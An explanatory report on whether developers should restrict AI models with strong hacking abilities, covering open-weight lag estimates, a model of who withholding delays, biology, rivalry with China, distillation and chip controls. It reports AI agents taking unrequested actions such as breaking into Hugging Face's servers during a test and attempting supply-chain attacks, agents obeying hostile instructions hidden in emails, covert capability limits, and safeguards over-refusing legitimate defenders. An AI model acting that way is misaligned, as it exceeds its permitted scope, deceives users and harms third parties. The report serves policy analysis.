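Giving a model only to trustworthy people would not solve the problem if the model takes harmful steps they didn't ask for. For example, a hospital might ask an agent to repair its booking system, and the agent might break into a supplier's computer to get a password it needs. Neither a background check on the hospital nor a filter on its requests would prevent the break-in, because the hospital had no bad intentions and asked for nothing forbidden. The developer has to make the model more reliable or watch it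 closely enough to stop it in time.

OpenAI thought it had made progress on this with GPT-6 Astra. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can behave perfectly in some situations and badly in others, so a developer can't assume that good results for one version will carry over to the next.

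OpenAI strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions before it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The model can still attempt another such action after monitoring stops one.

### Was Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "a step change". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued that the model was close to the existing trend. AISI's results give his view some support. Mythos Preview beat AISI's trend, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did too, which suggests that Anthropic was not far ahead.

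But a model can be on trend and still be the first that is dangerous enough to restrict. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model could complete tasks about 34 per cent longer than a model released two months earlier could, and two months was roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That may be enough to finish an attack that the older model could only begin. Marcus's argument is therefore a better objection to the claim that Mythos Preview was extraordinary than to the decision to restrict it.

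Restricting a model can also be good marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and Anthropic was able to announce some of the world's largest companies as partners when it restricted its model. OpenAI had earlier faced suspicion that it held back GPT-2 for publicity.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. It charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. In June it charged less than half as much for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits, so it could spare some capacity, but not necessarily enough to serve the public. The credits would buy 800 billion output tokens. Divided among 200 million people, that is 4,000 tokens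 each, or a few pages of text.

Anthropic replies that the model had found thousands of real flaws and that defenders needed to act before others had the same ability. Its conduct since then supports this better than the announcement does. Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely but still blocked hacking requests that customers wanted to make. A shortage of computing power might explain a short customer list, but it doesn't explain those blocks. The requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days also had "real costs" for the company. Marketing may still have played a part in April, since a restriction can be useful to a company and also justified.

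A shortage also seems unlikely to be the main reason for Google's own limits, at least by mid-October. Google offered Argon to developers at half price until the end of November, which a company struggling to meet demand would have had little reason to do.

### What happens to defenders who are refused help?

Many Fable 5 users complained that its safeguards were too broad. Anthropic agreed, and cited the complaints as evidence that the safeguards were strong. The complaints are weak evidence of this, because a filter can block a lot of honest work and still let some attackers through. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

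Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Fable 5 was apparently suspended over a request that programmers make every day, to read a program and fix its flaws. A filter that checks only the request must either block many defenders or let some attackers through. Developers can reduce the problem by checking who is asking, as they do in Daybreak and Fairwind.

Those checks are easier for some defenders to pass than for others. A bank has a security department that can fill in the forms, control access and keep the required records. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not have that support, even though a flaw in the software could affect thousands of companies. OpenAI argued in a cybersecurity action plan against confining advanced hacking abilities to "a small number of selected organizations", because a country's security depends on many kinds of defender.

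OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a more practical response, in which the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help and aimed to have it used within six months. It gave priority to water utilities, electricity companies, local governments, small banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software, starting in the United States. This answers much of the complaint if the money reaches those groups, though it also gives OpenAI many new customers. OpenAI also claims that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor, but this is less relevant because it concerns harmless requests in general, not the ambiguous ones that defenders make.

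A defender who is refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research instead of refusing openly. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy within about a day, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). If a developer used the same method on security work, a hospital could ask a model to check its software, get a deliberately poor answer, and conclude that the software was safe.

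## Does restricting a model help when open ones follow within months?

Restricting a model helps for a few months, and how much it helps depends on what defenders do in that time. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Companies can repair a lot of software in that time if they move quickly. In biology, a few months help less because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop. A restriction also delays defenders the developer has not approved, and supporters of open models argue that this does more harm than good.

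### Measuring the lag

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with the closed model that performs most like it, then counts the months between their release dates. It makes this comparison with two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. This four-month lag was the same at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, was about five months behind.

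The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the network attack, falling short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking in its own time. The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, not open models in general. That is the right basis for judging danger, because an attacker can download whichever open model works best.

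AISI puts less weight on the network attack because it has few such ranges, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. Two American groups reached similar estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI to assess the next version, GLM-5.3, which scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

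These estimates all describe past lags. In June 2026, an open model caught up with the best closed models of February, but none had yet caught up with Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains, and Epoch AI doubts, for the same reason, that past lags are a guide to the next one. If a lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a comparable open model would appear between January and April 2027. That would fit the NCSC's expectation of such models during 2027.

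### Why a short lag can look like a wide gap

Less than a month after GLM-5.2 had seemed to narrow the gap, another assessment suggested that it was still very wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, shortly before the company published its weights. The two institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking full control, which means it can run any code.

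| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% | 24% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | – |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 steps | 11 steps |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 | – |

The average score for the American models comes from The Decoder. The testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

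Kimi K3 failed to take full control in all 41 attempts. If its true success rate were above about 7 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of failing every time. An attacker who needs a finished browser exploit would get little from Kimi K3 alone, though a skilled person might be able to complete the work it had started. But the single complete attack on The Last Ones shows that anyone with enough computing power can now download a model capable of taking over a small, poorly defended network by itself, once it has a way in.

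These results are compatible with the short lag AISI reported. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, from February, averaged in AISI's earlier tests. Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. By that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind, within AISI's range. The gap in scores was wide because closed models had improved so much in those five months. Readers may conclude that open models pose little threat for now if they see only the scores, or that open models are almost level with closed ones if they see only the lag.

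The Decoder suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness, though nobody has shown that it was the cause. If it was, restricting access may help maintain the gap, because developers can't train on answers that the stronger model refuses to give the public.

A third comparison, from November 2026, made the gap look small again. Vals, an AI evaluation company, tested several models on simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81 per cent of its goals and DeepSeek's open model achieved 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report based on a WIRED article. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6 Sol used in the test only through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

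The averages hide a difference between the two networks. In the harder scenario, the models had to break into one company to reach another, and OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals while DeepSeek's achieved 21. If 81 and 73 per cent are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better than OpenAI's in the easier one, with about 78 per cent against 75. Any two competent models will score similarly on an easy test. But a criminal attacking a neglected network doesn't need the extra skill, so the two models would be about equally useful for that attack.

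Vals showed only that an open model had come close to GPT-6 Sol, a restricted model that was not OpenAI's strongest at hacking. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and on 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers of Daybreak Red, the stricter tier of the Daybreak programme. OpenAI reported that its previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity than the general model it offered to ordinary Daybreak members.

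The choice of test also affects how far open models appear to lag. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked roughly level with the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had selected for its own report, but did worse on several tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, including a hacking test. Another independent evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable on long attacks than earlier open models. On harder tasks that required original vulnerability research, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none.

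Most of these tests give each model the same number of attempts or tokens, but an attacker is limited by money. An attempt in Vals' tests cost between $17 and $46 with GPT-6 Sol and between $2 and $3 with DeepSeek's model. Suppose an attacker has $30 to spend on breaking into a network, and each attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time with a closed model and 10 per cent of the time with an open one. The attacker could buy one attempt with the closed model or twelve with the open one at $2.50 each. Twelve independent attempts would succeed at least once about 72 per cent of the time, so the weaker model would give the attacker a better chance.

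Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Eleven failed break-ins also give a security team eleven chances to notice the attack. The low price still matters, but defenders benefit from it too. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks it gives defenders a strong incentive to use open models, according to the Russian technology site the-geek.ru.

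### What defenders can do with four months, or seven

A lead helps only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. Suppose a new closed model can break into the systems of 1,000 hospitals. The hospitals learn about the flaws on the day of its restricted release, and each month they repair a fixed share of the systems still vulnerable. An open model with the same ability appears either four or seven months after that release.

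| Share repaired each month | Hospitals still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 698 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 |
| 50% | 63 | 8 |

If hospitals make repairs at the middle speed, three more months save 200 of them. The extra time saves only 117 if repairs are slow, because little gets repaired in three months, and only 55 if repairs are fast, because most of the repairs are already done. Faster repairs help more than extra time. Hospitals that repair half of their systems each month are much safer after four months than hospitals that repair a fifth each month are after seven. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC now wants organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Few hospitals could do that with a system that doctors are using.

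Finding the flaws also takes time, which can use up almost all of a short lead. If it takes two months, a four-month lead leaves two months for repairs, and at the middle speed 640 hospitals are still vulnerable when the open model arrives. A seven-month lead reduces that to 328. Publishing a repair is also risky, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not installed the update.

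There is some evidence that selected companies use early access. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, the 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Their own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the gain was smaller, at about 40 per cent.

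The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth, because those firms are more like the ones Anthropic chose. Even that comparison may exaggerate the effect, since Anthropic picked its partners and may have favored firms already putting more effort into security. The study also counted the flaws firms disclosed, not the systems their customers later repaired. It supports the claim that a restricted release helps a few large companies find more flaws, but it doesn't show how much safer anyone else became.

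Some delays are too short to achieve much of this. When Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was good at exploiting flaws, it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At a repair rate of 20 per cent a month, two weeks would protect about 106 of the 1,000 hospitals. Z.ai also wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls.

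A single delay isn't enough to fix every flaw, because the next closed model will find some that the last one missed. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate and the lag both hold steady, the best open model at any time can complete tasks about a third to a little over half as long as those the best closed model can complete. Defenders with restricted access would always be working on the next generation of attacks while everyone else dealt with the present one.

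### Who is delayed?

The hospital example assumes that the restriction delays attackers but not defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks what happens without that assumption. A spy agency that can't get a restricted model may steal it, copy it through distillation, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains free software can do few of these things, so a restriction might delay the volunteer longer than the agency.

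Commey divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who act only if it is easy, and defenders spread across many organisations. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each take a random amount of time to find an adequate substitute for the restricted model. In the paper's illustrative figures, the average is about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds one, 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders.

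After one year of restriction, 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute for the model. Publishing the weights at the start would have given all of them the model. By that measure, openness helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, and Commey proves that this holds whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders and the model is equally useful to both. But opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so nearly all of them would still lack one, and publication would help them most. Whether publication does more good than harm then depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much damage they do.

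Commey also works out when it helps to give a model to selected defenders first. The defenders must put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance that they manage it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's figures of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, the chance is about 50 per cent for a head start of four months and 63 per cent for seven. An unlimited head start would raise it only to 72 per cent, because some attackers will find another route first. When defenders are slow and attackers are fast, even an unlimited head start may help very little. In one of Commey's examples, where μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, the chance never exceeds one in nine.

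To compare whole policies, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Permanent control was best in 32.3 per cent of cases when Commey allowed a wider range, and in 7.7 per cent when the range was narrower. Control did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

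An important weakness of the model is its assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a rival company publishes a similar AI model, everyone can download it on the same day. If most people get their substitute that way, a restriction delays attackers and defenders about equally, and sophisticated attackers gain an advantage only from other routes, such as theft. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, though Kimi K3 was good enough to attack a weak network but not to take control of a browser.

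Being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a small hospital will not have but a well-funded criminal group could rent. Commey concedes that AISI's lag between release dates does not measure how long any particular group takes to get a usable substitute, and that nobody has measured how many attackers would act only if the weights were public. Whether restriction helps depends on those two quantities. The paper is mainly useful for showing that the claim "restriction buys time" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

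### Who gains from open hacking models?

Mark Zuckerberg thinks restriction mostly holds back people with good intentions. In his August 2026 essay, he called concentration in a few hands AI's biggest risk and argued for distributing the technology broadly. He had earlier argued for open models because large institutions can use them to hold off attackers with less computing power. Anthropic's restricted programme is partly a response to the same problem, since it also tries to get strong models to defenders, but it lets one company choose which defenders get them.

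In July 2026, safeguards on closed models hindered the investigation of a real attack. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face's security staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed models through the ordinary API, but the models refused because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Commey recounts that the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis. This also kept the attackers' data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

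Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from this that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones" (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*). His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he was also describing a problem his staff had just had to solve in an emergency.

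The case supports part of what he said. An open model helped a defender after closed ones had refused, and a defender who has to wait days for approval may lose the chance to limit an attack. But Hugging Face only needed a model that would not refuse, and GLM-5.2 did the work despite being months behind the frontier. A closed developer could meet the same need by approving incident investigators in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had fewer restrictions on security work. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that companies have their own vetted model ready in case those safeguards get in the way. A developer could supply that model privately.

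Nobody knows how often this happens. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and a single incident can't show how many investigators are blocked or how much harm the same safeguards prevent.

Opponents of open release can point out that these models' safeguards are easy to get around. During AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when testers asked again a few times. A criminal turned away by a closed model's filters could do the same with V4-Pro. Refusals would still be worth adding, even though an expert can remove them, because many opportunists will not bother. Commey assumes, for illustration, that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13 per cent. If that is even roughly right, an open developer that omits them is giving up protection that would hinder defenders only slightly.

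In hacking, then, wide access helps both attackers and defenders, and the balance varies between organisations. A bank with its own security staff can use an open model to search its systems for flaws, though it gains less if it already has access to a restricted one. A criminal who attacks badly maintained networks gets cheap help without the risk of being reported. A small organisation with nobody to run the model or install repairs may benefit under either policy only when somebody else fixes the software it uses. Restricting a model for a few months can help such an organisation a good deal if suppliers such as Microsoft use the time to fix their software. Keeping the restriction after a comparable open model has appeared helps much less and continues to block honest investigators.

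### Why biology is different

The lag AISI reports applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. The lag in biological knowledge may be at least as short, since two Chinese open-weight models matched OpenAI's o3 on a biology test in August 2025.

The larger difference is in what defenders can do with a lead. An update can fix a software flaw, but it can't remove people's vulnerability to a new virus. Dario Amodei replies to supporters of openness that biology may favour attackers, because a defence could take years even in the best case. If it took three years, a four-month lead would cover 11 per cent of the time needed and a seven-month lead 19 per cent. A short delay is therefore unlikely to be long enough, but it could still be useful, because better screening of DNA orders might be quicker and would protect against many different viruses.

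A delay also prevents anyone from misusing the model in the meantime. Suppose a widely available model would add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Withholding it for four months would avoid about 0.33 of a percentage point, and for seven months about 0.58. With so many lives at risk, that could easily justify the wait. But once an open model arrives, the yearly risk is as high as it would have been without the restriction, whereas in the hospital example the delay permanently reduced the number of targets.

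The argument that every defender needs access is also weaker for biology. Millions of people maintain software that a hacker could attack, and no company can vet them all. Far fewer develop vaccines or trace outbreaks, and most of them work for universities, companies and public agencies that a developer can check. Restricting a model with dangerous biological capabilities therefore excludes a smaller share of defenders, and opening it to the public adds fewer defenders for every potential attacker.

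The case for restricting such a model is stronger in biology than in hacking, but one developer acting alone has less lasting effect there. A developer can keep its closed model behind filters for years, but an open model with the same skills may appear within months. The effect would last longer if developers of open models kept those skills out of their models, for instance by filtering the training data.

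## How does rivalry with China affect the judgement?

Most of the open models that narrowed the gap with American closed ones in 2026 came from Chinese companies. When an American developer decides whether to publish a model, it is therefore also deciding what a rival state can use. Rivalry can make a model look more dangerous, because an army may be able to use something that wouldn't help a terrorist. It can also make withholding a model look dangerous, because other countries may come to depend on Chinese models instead.

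### A weak model in a strong army

Suppose a model saves people who read intercepted messages a tenth of their time. A criminal gang of five gains half a person's work, while an intelligence service with 10,000 analysts gains the work of 1,000 people. Neither gains a new way to kill anyone, so a test for help with weapons or hacking would not detect the benefit. States also care about their position relative to each other. If both sides already have such a model, publishing another changes little, but if only one side has it, publishing it gives away that side's advantage.

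In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the army's leading research academy, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer questions on military subjects, and wanted it to process intelligence and support commanders' decisions. They claimed it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army was using the tool. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much, because it had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue.

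Meta said that the use was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. This is a good answer about ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers could have built on a Chinese model instead, but a weaker one about publishing models in general, because the licence had not stopped the researchers and nothing would stop them from using a newer Llama.

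Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, as an exception to its ban on military use. Nick Clegg argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. But the Chinese army could download the same versions that Meta was offering the Pentagon and benefit from them too, so Meta's case depends on America gaining more from openness than China does.

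### Is a rival's own model the main danger?

Dario Amodei mainly fears a model that an authoritarian government builds for its own use, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he therefore opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would not weaken the Chinese army or stop criminals, who are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

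He would rather deny China advanced chips. His argument relies on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. China makes too few good chips, so he concludes that it can't overtake the United States without American ones.

Amodei is right that open weights matter little when China already has the stronger model. They matter more when the stronger model is American, because publishing it would give China a model it could not yet build. His argument is therefore a reason not to worry much about American firms using Kimi K3, but it doesn't justify an American company publishing its best model. He also assumes that computing power will continue to determine who leads, while Chinese developers are trying to get more out of each chip. And a lead in AI becomes a military lead only after an army has fitted the model into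 its weapons and staff work.

### Distillation and Kimi K3

To distil a closed model, a competitor sends it many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This is cheap because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive trial and error. Companies can legitimately use the method to make smaller versions of their own models, but American developers forbid others to build competing models this way.

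Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this in February 2026. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* gives Anthropic's estimate of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, accounted for over 3.4 million of the exchanges.

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House made a more specific accusation. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the company had built a platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's newest chips and used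 others in Thailand.

Moonshot had denied the general charge a day earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a copy of existing models and that its gains came from original changes to its architecture. He described a training method that he said got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as other methods got out of 40 trillion. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked the release of K3 but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

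Kratsios published no evidence, as several researchers noted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The dates also cast doubt on his claim. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for about three days in June, and then again from 1 July. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that the 15 days between Fable's return and K3's launch were enough for distillation. At a hypothetical 200,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected 3 million in that time, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But it would have had little time to train on them, so Fable could at most have shaped the last stage of K3's training.

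There is better evidence that Moonshot learned from some version of Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked this up from Claude's text on the public web, but deliberate training on Claude's output would also explain it. In late November, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). On this evidence, Moonshot probably trained on the output of American models, but nobody has shown publicly that it copied Fable, or how much of K3's ability came from copying.

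### Limits by country and ownership

These fears give developers a reason to ask where a customer comes from, even if the customer wants nothing dangerous. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not supply, wherever those companies operated. It feared that they might have to share data with their governments, help the military, or distil its models. The rule stops a Chinese parent company from buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it also shuts out subsidiaries that only want help with bookkeeping.

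In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A nationality rule is hard to apply to a service that people join with an email address, and a determined state can use someone else's identity.

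Anthropic has since relied more on watching what customers do. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic reported in October. Users can no longer edit the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, and a two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction. Anthropic claimed that it had cut how much reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99 per cent and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It put the detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to accounts, the detector could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate ones.

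The measures seem to be working for now. According to one of Reuters' sources, they helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been due in November. But Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google and Meta, which supports Anthropic's warning that distillation moves to whichever service has the weakest defences.

### The case for strong American open models

Supporters of openness fear that other countries will build on Chinese models if American companies keep their best ones closed. Some already do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly described open models as having "geostrategic value".

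China's gain from this is less obvious. It can't switch off a model that Japan has already downloaded, so its influence comes mostly from the next version, which it could delay, restrict or offer on conditions. Developers whose products rely on one family of models may find it expensive to switch. A model's makers can also shape what it tells people about politics, and the model's weaknesses spread to everything built on it.

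CAISI, the US government's testing body, looked for these last two problems in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, it hid hostile instructions in material an agent had to read, such as an email. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

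In this evaluation, the danger came mostly from relying on DeepSeek's models. CAISI found them less capable than the best American models, particularly at programming and hacking. But if a ministry uses an AI agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email, it has a security problem even if the model could never design a weapon. The jailbreak result matters less because people can remove the refusals from any open model.

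The administration had instructed CAISI to look for Chinese government narratives in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to promote American AI. These political aims are a reason to examine what CAISI chose to measure, but they don't make its measurements wrong. CAISI's findings also describe models from 2025. A company can retrain an open model to resist hostile instructions or answer political questions differently, but it has to know about the problem and pay for the work.

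### Would a ban on Chinese weights help?

When Zhou surveyed proposed restrictions in mid-October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open models from general commercial use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would place similar limits on the Pentagon, including on models fine-tuned or distilled from a listed company's model. Neither had become law at the time of Zhou's survey.

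A ban on government use fits what CAISI found, because it keeps models that are easy to hijack away from sensitive work. It wouldn't stop the Chinese army or criminals from using those models. The rule on derived models would be hard to enforce, since a model's weights don't contain a reliable record of whose answers it was trained on.

A general ban would do more harm and be less effective. American businesses would lose cheap models, including the kind Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, and criminals could still download them. Amodei and the technology companies that signed an open letter supporting open weights agree on this, though they disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

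The government also has the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration still had not used the list against Chinese developers of open models over distillation. A listing would limit what DeepSeek could buy, but the weights it has already published would stay in circulation.

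### Export controls on computing power

The most forceful American measure so far restricts Chinese developers' access to chips abroad. Those who could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. The rule covers arrangements involving the equivalent of more than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

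A rough calculation shows what that limit means. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). With 750 chips, that would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little over two years. A company could still run or fine-tune a model below the limit, but it could not train a new flagship in reasonable time. Renting small amounts from several operators would help only partly, because the chips need fast connections to each other.

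One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. With a twelve-month interval, the average age of the best Moonshot model an attacker could download would rise from about three months to about six. That increase is nearly as long as the shortest estimate of the lag in hacking, but it would hold attackers back only if no other open developer filled the gap.

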